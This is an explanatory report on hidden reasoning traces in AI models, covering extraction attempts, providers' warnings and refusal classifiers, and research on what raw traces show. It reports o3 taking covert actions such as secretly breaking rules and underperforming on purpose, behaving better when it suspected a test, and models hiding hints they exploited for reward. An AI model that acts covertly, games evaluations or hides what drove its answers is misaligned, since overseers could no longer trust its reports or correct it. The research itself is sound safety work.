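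TARS would let a developer show nearly all of a model's reasoning, but the result could be worse for an outside reader than a summary. It removes sentences like "Wait, I made a mistake," the kind that someone checking the answer most needs. Hartman and colleagues designed the deletions to be hard to detect, so the reader might mistake the edited trace for the original.

Javaheri and colleagues expect defenses that look for patterns across many requests to work better. A single request for a worked proof could come from a student or a competitor, but tens of thousands of similar requests from linked accounts are stronger evidence of a competitor. Anthropic says it has built such detection tools, including some that look for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues think existing systems probably identify campaigns only after they have taken place.

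### The case for openness

Critics objected to hidden traces from the start. Willison, a software developer who writes widely read notes on language models, called OpenAI's decision "a big step backwards" the day o1 appeared. He builds programs on these models and objected to running a complex request while the company hid key details of how the model handled it. Asimov's Addendum extends the complaint to people who rely on AI for legal, medical or personal decisions, because they bear the consequences of a bad answer but can't inspect how the model reached it.

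The distillation studies strengthen the critics' case, because copiers and investigators need different things from a trace. A copier can use any reasoning that leads to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether their reconstructions match GPT-5.4 mini's real traces, and that it makes no difference for training a student. But an invented trace is worthless to someone investigating why a model gave harmful advice. Hiding the text therefore deprives investigators of evidence, while a determined copier can apparently still get much of the benefit by other means.

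A developer could reply that even a partial obstacle to competitors is worth having, and that the raw text is easier to use than a reconstruction. The results with R1 partly support this, since the weak model's reconstructions recovered only half of the gain. Summaries also still leave out passwords and other secrets.

Asimov's Addendum proposes graduated access. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would receive full traces, safety researchers would receive enough to test their methods, and regulators would be able to audit decisions in high-risk systems. This might work because copying a model's reasoning takes many examples. In the Cornell Tech study, Qwen scored below its starting point on MATH500 after 5,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, though it had already improved on JEEBench. After 15,000 queries, it scored 80.8% on MATH500. A researcher studying how a model handles one kind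 of request might learn a lot from a few hundred traces.

A simple limit on raw traces per account would not be enough, because the developer would have to know who was behind each account. If Anthropic's figures are right, the alleged campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account. A limit of 500 raw traces per account would still allow 24,000 accounts to collect 12 million.

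## What happens to people who try to obtain the hidden reasoning?

Within about a week of announcing o1 in September 2024, OpenAI was emailing warnings to people who had probed the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic now relies more on software that refuses requests for hidden reasoning as they arrive, and the company charges for the refusals. Neither approach reliably distinguishes researchers from competitors, and at least one research team has avoided experimenting on closed models because of the developers' terms.

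### The warnings of September 2024

Enthusiasts went after the raw reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini, the first two o1 models, as soon as OpenAI announced them, according to 80.lv's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. Some of them then received an email. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*, OpenAI told them to stop and to use ChatGPT in line with its terms and usage policies. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, gives the stated ground, which was that OpenAI had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". ("Strawberry" was o1's code name.)

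Further violations could lead to "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". 80.lv explains that this was OpenAI's internal name for o1, so OpenAI was threatening to remove users' access to the new model, not to their whole ChatGPT account. Landymore calls this a threat to ban users, but he doesn't report that anyone lost access. All three articles draw on one Ars Technica report, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation.

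The wording of the emails is better established than what triggered them. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who received one, had been attempting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards. His case fits the reason OpenAI gave. An X user called thebes claimed to get the warning whenever a prompt included the words "reasoning trace". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a policy warning inside the chat after telling the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace, according to PC Gamer. Other users reported warnings for the word "reasoning" alone.

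If Goodside was right about the cause, OpenAI's system flagged the phrase regardless of his intent. But these users were guessing at a rule they couldn't see. Someone who spends an evening probing a model sends many messages, any of which could trigger the flag. The claim that the word "reasoning" alone was enough is the hardest to believe, since OpenAI promoted o1 for its reasoning and ordinary users must have typed the word often. A proper test would send pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspect phrase, but any flagged prompt might be the additional violation that leads OpenAI to revoke the tester's access.

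### What the terms forbid now

OpenAI still sends warnings. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice, not an immediate suspension, and lists attempts to bypass safety systems among the common reasons for one. Continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation of the account, which is a heavier penalty than losing access to one model.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, prohibit four things that bear on hidden reasoning:

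- trying to reverse engineer the service or discover its underlying components, including its models;
- extracting data or output automatically;
- bypassing protective measures;
- using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI.

None of these clauses mentions reasoning traces. Asking a model how it reached an answer is not obviously reverse engineering, but OpenAI could argue that the hidden trace is an underlying component, or that hiding it is a protective measure. OpenAI can suspend an account if it determines that the user broke the terms, so in practice OpenAI is the first to interpret them. Past tolerance gives users little protection, because OpenAI states that failing to enforce a clause does not waive its right to enforce it later.

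The rule on automatic extraction could cover harmless work. A researcher who writes a script to put a thousand questions to ChatGPT and save the reasoning summaries may breach it without seeking anything hidden. Using the API is safer, because a mid-2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business and API customers prohibited extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", which does not rule out ordinary requests. That version also banned reverse engineering and bypassing protective measures.

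OpenAI's general terms and its *Europe Terms of Use* both ban reverse engineering except where local law forbids such a ban. The exception applies only to that clause, so a researcher who relied on it could still be held to the separate clause on protective measures.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's terms and usage policy prohibit illicit distillation on an industrial scale. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's Gemini API terms, along with the other two companies' rules, when describing provider restrictions on reverse engineering, automated extraction and the training of competing models.

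### Refusals labeled "reasoning_extraction"

Anthropic's newest models come with classifiers, programs that sort requests by type and can decline them. When a classifier declines a request, the programmer gets a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, a label for the policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines one label, "reasoning_extraction", as a request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the text of its response. Anthropic lists six models that may refuse for this reason, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. With the label, the user knows which rule the request broke, while the people who got OpenAI's 2024 emails had to guess.

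The person who receives the refusal may not have written the words that triggered it. Those words can be in a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives the model) or in the description of a tool. Many such instructions are probably left over from a time when asking a model to show its work was routine advice. Google Cloud's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning*, for example, still recommends it to improve responses, so a prompt that follows Google's guidance could fail when a programmer moves it to Claude.

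Users may still ask Claude to explain an answer. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, or a summary of the actions the model took. Someone who doubts a medical answer can therefore ask which findings support it and which would count against it. Anthropic directs users who want to see how the model reasoned to the reasoning summary.

The boundary is unclear, however. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warned in June 2026 that even an instruction to *explain* internal reasoning could trigger the refusal. "Explain your answer" and "explain your reasoning" mean nearly the same thing to most people, but only the first is clearly safe. At that time, programmers could expect a flagged request to go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now recommends no substitute model for this category and tells programmers to change the prompt. They can contact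 support if the reworded request also fails.

Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output. It also charges for such early refusals in two other categories, biology and building competing AI models, but not in some others, such as cybersecurity. The charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the company's safeguards. Each charge covers only the text the user sent, so it is small for one short question but adds up for someone sending a million.

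As of September 2026, Anthropic justifies the billing by saying that it measures few false positives in these categories, but it doesn't give the rate. Even with no false positives, the classifier could block every researcher who asks for a model's internal reasoning, because "reasoning_extraction" is an accurate label for that request even when the purpose is good, such as studying honesty in AI models. By contrast, a biology classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question has made a mistake.

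Anthropic seems to regard such requests mainly as attempts at copying. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which it wrote for users of its apps, lists the three billed categories as biology, frontier model development and "distillation". Programmers apparently see the last of these as "reasoning_extraction".

### How the rules shape research

Lu and colleagues, at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan and UC Berkeley, studied whether hiding a model's traces stops users from obtaining useful reasoning. The team tested open-weight models rather than the commercial services that hide traces, explaining that major providers restrict the activities the study would have involved. They recorded each model's trace but treated it as hidden from an imagined attacker.

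Because the researchers had the original traces, they could compare the text they obtained with the originals, which they could not have done with a closed model. They scored the match from 0 to 1 by how much of the wording appeared in both texts in the same order.

The scores ranged from 0.088 for a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family to 0.355 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. Because they varied fourfold among six models that anyone can download, the study gives little basis for predicting how a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic would do. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that closed systems may protect their traces differently, and they caution against treating the defenses they tested as stand-ins for commercial ones, whose effectiveness matters most to the public.

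Besides the terms, they mention the risk of misuse in their ethics statement as a reason not to train models on closed models' outputs. A single paper can't show how common such decisions are, since a team that drops a project because of a developer's terms usually publishes nothing about it.

Javaheri and colleagues used a security flaw to get hidden traces from two closed models. Their results are better evidence about commercial models than experiments on open-weight substitutes, but such a study is hard to repeat once the company fixes the flaw.

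Anthropic's newer technical restrictions may also complicate ordinary research. On four recent models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, only the account that created an encrypted reasoning block, or a linked account, can use that block. Suppose one university records a long conversation in which Claude behaves strangely, and sends the file to another university to see whether the behavior continues. The second team's request will run, but Anthropic will drop the earlier reasoning without returning an error. If Claude then behaves normally, the team may conclude that the first result was a fluke, without realizing that Claude no longer had its earlier reasoning.

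Anthropic has reasons for this rule besides keeping its methods secret. A reasoning block may contain private information that the person sharing a transcript can't see. The rule also makes it harder for people copying its models to move their transcripts to new accounts after Anthropic bans their old ones. In giving this last reason, Anthropic confirms that it bans accounts for distillation, but it doesn't say how many it has banned or whether any belonged to researchers.

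### Does good faith protect a researcher?

In security research, a "safe harbor" is a company's advance promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows agreed rules. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no such promise and no exception for research, though the company could still give permission through a separate program or a private agreement. Without such permission, a researcher's main protection is to appeal after a warning or suspension. OpenAI invites people who appeal to include context about their usage, so researchers can explain what they were studying.

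An appeal may come too late for a study already under way, and the researcher would be unlikely to get compensation. OpenAI's US terms require arbitration for most disputes and limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months.

Developers have difficulty telling researchers from copiers because both can send exactly the same request. The prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, which asked for the reasoning behind an answer, could also have come from someone investigating a bad answer. Volume makes the problem worse. Suppose 200 researchers send 500 such requests each, while one copier sends a million. Ten of every eleven requests then come from the copier, so the company sees mostly copying in its traffic, but if it refuses every such request, it also turns away all 200 researchers.

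Evidence about accounts can help identify copiers, but relying on it also leads to errors. When Anthropic tightened the conditions for sending encrypted reasoning back to its API, it acknowledged that the restricted practice had legitimate uses and offered other ways to serve them. It applied the change first to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Opus 5.5, the stricter rule therefore applies to a graduate student who opened an account in September but not to a copier who opened one in July.

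## What has been discovered by reading raw traces?

Researchers who study open-weight models can avoid most of these restrictions. They can read every trace in full, count what it contains, and restart the model from the middle of it. Most published findings about raw traces therefore come from DeepSeek-R1, related models, and small models trained in similar ways. Findings about closed models come from the few groups that have had access to their raw traces.

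A pattern in a trace's text does not by itself show how the model reached its answer. For example, "Wait, that's wrong" may mark a real change in the computation, or the model may simply have learned that such phrases often appear in worked solutions. Only some of the studies below can distinguish between these explanations.

### Backtracking and the "aha moment"

Backtracking means dropping a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. The best-known example comes from a partly trained version of R1-Zero, which was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After several lines of algebra, the trace reads "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and the model starts again from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a sign that reinforcement learning had led the model to develop problem-solving strategies by itself. In the published excerpt, though,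 the model begins the second attempt by squaring both sides, just as it began the first.

To measure the change over training, DeepSeek-AI asked three people for words that suggest reflection and merged their answers into a list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. The model used "wait" occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and its use rose suddenly only after step 8,000.

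Longer traces may explain part of the increase in reflective words. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's correct answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the model it started from. If DeepSeek-AI did not adjust its word count for this eightfold increase in length, reflective words may make up no larger a share of the text than before.

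Liu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had created the behavior. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the general language model from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. It already wrote "Aha!" in one solution and, in another about Pascal's triangle, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They counted such cases by combining a list of 15 words and phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", with a second language model's judgment. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false alarms. Even "check again" could produce one, as when a solution said to increase a number and check again.

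The base model already produced a fair number of these reflections, and training made them more common in R1-Zero. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites another study that found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning could have had any effect.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the traces may also have grown longer because the training method divides each attempt's advantage by its length. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.6 has a penalty of 0.0006 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.00006 if it is 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which could lengthen traces without improving the reasoning.

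### What training added

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models can also carry out the steps that reasoning traces describe, which word counts can't establish. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they recorded reasoning models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, and used an algorithm to sort the sentences of the traces into between 5 and 15 types of reasoning step. For each type, they found a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the base model toward that type of step when added to its activations.

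The base model then wrote the solutions, and the reasoning model determined only where to steer it and toward which type of step. With models trained by reinforcement learning alone, steering at roughly 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model. With models distilled from R1, the same procedure closed only 11%.

This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. But the test didn't include R1-Zero, and the combined system needed the trained reasoning model running beside the base model, so the base model never had to decide on its own when to use a step.

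Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They took a steering vector from the activations of an ordinary Llama model and added it to a version of that model distilled from R1. The distilled model then wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but the same vector had no such effect on the ordinary Llama.

The vector came from activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, and it did not work simply by making the word "wait" more likely. This is evidence about the computation because it connects the backtracking to something in the model before the word appears. But the connection is loose, since Ward and colleagues found that the internal pattern and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other. They also studied only one reasoning model.

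On this evidence, both sides of the "aha moment" dispute are partly right. DeepSeek-AI was right that training changed how often the model rechecked its work and probably how well it used the results. But the phrase is poor evidence of a new ability, since the base model could already write it.

### Does changing course help?

Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, generated 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

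d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, applied a stricter definition to more than a million traces, mostly from small models they had trained themselves. They counted a "shift" only if the trace abandoned one strategy for a different one. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers. About 6.3% of all traces contained a shift.

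| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

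The smallest model's combined accuracy across the three tasks was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one. That comparison makes shifts look worse than they are, because about five-sixths of the traces with shifts came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

The mathematics results are more informative. For the smallest model, the raw gap is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to about 8 between attempts at the same problem. Much of the raw gap therefore arose because the model changed course more often on hard problems. The remaining 8 points don't prove that changing course did harm, since the model may change course because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

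The figures for R1 are hard to use. The study gives R1's shift rate as about 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, on the same set of problems. It also puts R1's accuracy at roughly 53%, far below the 97.3% that DeepSeek-AI reported for that set, so the test may have cut R1's reasoning short.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also forced the issue by running each problem again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that about 23% of the wrong answers became right and about 23% of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because there were about twice as many wrong answers to begin with. The instruction would probably do less for a model that is usually right.

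Models can also change course without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that carry out extra internal steps without producing a trace. At each step, the researchers checked which multiple-choice answer was leading. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps in a row, then another led for at least three and became the final answer.

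This happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The presence or absence of "wait" therefore doesn't reliably show whether a useful revision took place.

Readers would have learned little of this from the final answer, because a finished solution normally leaves out the attempts that the model abandoned.

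### Switching between languages

Like R1-Zero, OpenAI's o1 may mix languages as it reasons. TechSpot reported that users who asked o1 questions in English saw the displayed reasoning switch to Chinese, Persian or other languages before the answer arrived in English. Those users were reading summaries, so they couldn't tell whether the raw trace had switched at the same point, or at all.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measures mixing by entropy, which is zero when a trace uses one language and rises as the text is spread more evenly across several. For languages with shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

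entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A trace that is 90% English and 10% Chinese has a language-mixing score of about 0.47, and an even split scores 1. Across models and languages, scores rose with task difficulty. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, which suggests that models switch to the languages they handle best.

Training seems to be an important cause of language mixing in reasoning traces. When DeepSeek-AI trained a small distilled model without its language reward, the traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, and performance fell slightly in coding but not in mathematics. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) also attributes English-Chinese mixing to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

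The same study tested whether mixing languages helps. When the researchers prevented a model from switching languages, its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 fell by a statistically significant amount. They then trained a small program to predict which switches would be useful, and the model did better when guided by this program than when kept to one language.

They conclude that switching is a "deliberate strategy", but the experiments support a more modest claim, that allowing switches can improve accuracy. Blocking a switch also forces the model to replace a likely word with a less likely one, which could itself cause some of the loss in accuracy. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), which introduces eight measures of switching, describes the mechanisms as still poorly understood.

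When a model reasons partly in Chinese but answers entirely in English, the answer gives no sign of the switch. Readers of the raw trace can easily see the switch, though it can make the reasoning harder to check.

### Which sentences change the answer?

A trace may have more than a hundred sentences, and counting types of sentence doesn't reveal which ones mattered. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point in a trace. To test one sentence, they did the following:

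1. They cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence in its place each time.
2. They cut the trace just after the original sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, they kept only the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If q(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a without the original sentence, and p(a) is the share with it, then:

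importance = sum over all answers of q(a) × log(q(a) ÷ p(a))

Suppose that without the sentence, 20% of runs end in "19" and 80% in "20", and that with it the shares are reversed. The importance is then about 0.83, using natural logarithms. If the sentence doesn't change the shares, the importance is zero.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that began a backtrack, influenced the answer more than calculations or recalled facts. The researchers call the most influential sentences "thought anchors".

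One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the trace began with an approach that leads to 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped, so the correct answer is 19. Over sentences 6 to 12, the runs became less likely to end correctly. The chance of a correct answer rose sharply at sentence 13, which introduced the idea of converting the number to decimal first. The model then converted it to 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 binary digits, flagged the conflict with 20, and eventually explained it by the leading zero.

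An older method would have missed the importance of sentence 13. That method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, so it assigns the most importance to calculations, and at sentence 13 the model had not yet done the calculation. Resampling lets the model finish, so it assigns importance to the sentence that led to the calculation.

Resampling is stronger evidence than counting words because it changes the text and measures what happens to the answer. But it doesn't explain how a sentence affects the answer inside the model, so Bogdan and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Some parts of the model concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often the planning and checking ones. But the correlation between this attention and a sentence's measured effect on later sentences was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect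 agreement.

How much a single sentence affects the answer also depends on the problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, one sentence can determine whether it succeeds, but on an easy problem almost any sentence could be replaced without changing the answer. The finding that a few sentences have great influence may therefore not apply to the easy questions that make up much of ordinary use.

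Hartman and colleagues, whose defense against distillation deletes such sentences, used the attention measure to test whether a student model picks up its teacher's anchors. On mathematics traces, the correlation between the two models' rankings of sentences rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it, so most of the agreement existed before distillation. Some of it may come from a sentence's position in the trace, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge can distort the attention scores.

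An outsider who sees only the answer "19" can't identify sentence 13. Asking the question 100 times would show how often the model answers 19 or 20, but not where the attempts that reach 19 diverge from those that reach 20. Finding that point requires both the raw trace and a way to restart the model partway through it.

### Giving up early and carrying on too long

Readers of raw traces have also described models that drop a promising approach before finishing it, and models that keep working after they have found the solution. Researchers often call these faults "underthinking" and "overthinking", but the terms also cover broader problems.

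*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which uses the broader sense, examines models trained on a mixture of direct solutions from DeepSeek-V3 and backtracking solutions from R1. Starting the trace with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently produced the backtracking style, with longer responses and better mathematics scores. Without a fixed opening, the models often used the wrong style. They backtracked on factual questions, where it lowered accuracy, and backtracked too little on arithmetic problems with altered premises.

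One opening word can affect the style of a whole trace, so it is risky to read too much into a trace's tone. A long, self-critical trace may have that style because of how it happened to begin. These results concern a model's overall style and don't measure how often it abandons a correct approach or continues after solving the problem.

Resampling could measure both. If most runs from one point in a trace end correctly and most runs from a slightly later point do not, the model has probably left a good path. If nearly all runs from a point give the same answer, further work is unlikely to change it. Bogdan and colleagues set this threshold at 98% and excluded everything after the point where a trace reached it from their analysis.

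In the binary problem, 19 appears in the trace by about sentence 41, and the explanation of the discrepancy is still under way at sentence 66. The trace contains two conflicting answers, so it was reasonable to check which was right. A measure of overthinking that counts the sentences after the first correct answer would not distinguish this check from pointless repetition.

Readers can't detect either fault from the final answer alone. They can't tell whether a model that answered wrongly never found the right method or found it and gave up on it, or how much of the work behind a right answer came after the model had solved the problem.

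### What evaluators saw in o3

The most detailed public account of raw traces from OpenAI's closed models is a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had access to o3's raw traces and looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

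Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, o3 initially took covert actions in 13% of cases. OpenAI then trained it to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and the rate fell to 0.4%. The rate for a smaller model, o4-mini, fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

The traces made this apparent success harder to interpret because they often included remarks that the situation might be a test of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. To find out whether these remarks affected the model's behavior, the researchers altered them. The model took covert actions less often when the trace described the situation as a test and more often when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing tests.

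Someone who saw only o3's actions and answers would have seen a thirtyfold improvement and had much less reason to doubt it. The traces contained remarks that the situation might be a test, which gave a specific reason for doubt, and the experiment checked whether that doubt was justified. Counting the remarks alone would have been weaker evidence, because a model can write "this may be a test" out of habit, or respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

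The traces also repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "watchers" in places where their ordinary meanings made little sense. If these words have drifted from their usual meanings, "watchers" may not refer to people monitoring the model. A reader needs further evidence to say what the words do in the model's reasoning.

One possible cause is training that rewards only correct answers, which can reinforce an odd word in a successful attempt even if the word didn't help. The words could also have acquired a private use that helps the model. Researchers could test this by replacing the odd words with plain equivalents and resampling, but this would require running o3 from the middle of its own traces.

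Schoen and colleagues warn that raw traces will become less useful for oversight as models move further from standard English. Outsiders can't check whether the closed models of 2026 have done so, because a summarizer may turn strange wording into ordinary prose. Even if raw excerpts read normally, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had changed its training so that the odd language never developed or had penalized the words directly. Penalties could clean up the text without removing the underlying behavior, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

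## How much does a raw trace reveal about how the model reached its answer?

OpenAI and Apollo Research learned much from o3's traces, but they had to alter the text to find out whether the remarks about tests affected the model's behavior. With any trace, it can be unclear whether what is written affected what the model did. Faithfulness, as defined earlier, is whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a given behavior, such as cheating.

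An unfaithful trace can still be easy to monitor. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, gives an invented example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model gets a math problem that is too hard for it and a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. In its trace, the model tries the problem and fails, then claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. Later it adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The trace is unfaithful because there was no dream, but a reader looking for cheating would notice that the arithmetic leading to 23 has nothing to do with the problem.

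Many of the percentages people quote about untrustworthy traces measure faithfulness, but someone watching for sabotage needs monitorability. The two can differ widely for the same model.

### The tests of 2023

Two papers from 2023, before o1, supplied most of the methods. Turpin and colleagues added a bias to their prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert or correct options that followed a pattern. The bias changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The online post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the bias changes the answer and no trace mentions it, the written reasoning can't be the only route from question to answer, which the post treats as unsurprising.

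Lanham and colleagues interfered with the reasoning itself. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, lists their four probes:

- ask for the answer with no reasoning, and see whether it stays the same;
- insert a mistake into the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes;
- reword the reasoning, and see whether the answer survives;
- replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, and see whether the answer survives.

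These probes test whether the answer depends on the text. Mehta used the immediate-answer probe on four commercial models, with 100 grade-school mathematics problems and the visible working the models wrote when prompted. The working changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that can solve a problem without written steps gives the same answer with or without them, even if the steps describe exactly how it would have solved the problem, so the lower figure doesn't show that Claude's working was less honest.

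This problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that Lanham and colleagues got a higher faithfulness score for a 13-billion-parameter model than for much smaller and much larger models. One possible explanation is that the smallest models couldn't make good use of their written reasoning and the largest often didn't need it.

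Mehta's results suggest the probe is also unstable. When he sampled five solutions to each problem instead of one, Claude's score rose from 27% to 89%. If he scored each solution separately, as his method describes, sampling more of them from the same model should have left the average about the same. A jump that large probably comes from the measurement.

### The hint test

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic adapted Turpin's idea to reasoning models in 2025, and Young later repeated their test on 12 open-weight models. Young's version works like this:

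1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Suppose it picks C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to B.
4. Give the trace to a grader, which decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is then:

faithfulness rate = switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

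Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned during training to exploit such hints for reward, and these models mentioned the hints in their traces less than 2% of the time.

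Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and ran the models 41,832 times in all. The five kinds that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches. The sixth rearranged the answer options and rarely worked. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the overall rate was 69.7%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

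The kind of hint affected the acknowledgment rate about as much as the choice of model did. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of hints attributed to a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those attributed to the model's own answer in an earlier conversation. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to mention rule-breaking, and that admitting deference to an authority may conflict with their training to reason independently.

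R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young offers three explanations. His hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and his grader may have applied a broader definition. He did not run the two versions of the test side by side, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### How much depends on the grader

Young examined the effect of the grader separately in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) by giving the same 10,276 traces to three graders. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as a mention of the professor. The second ran the same search and sent the traces without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every trace on whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

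| Model | Keyword search | Keyword search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The graders disagreed most about traces involving the professor. The keyword search with the panel classified 97.3% of them as faithful, while Claude classified 53.9% as faithful. The search and panel accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted two that they rejected.

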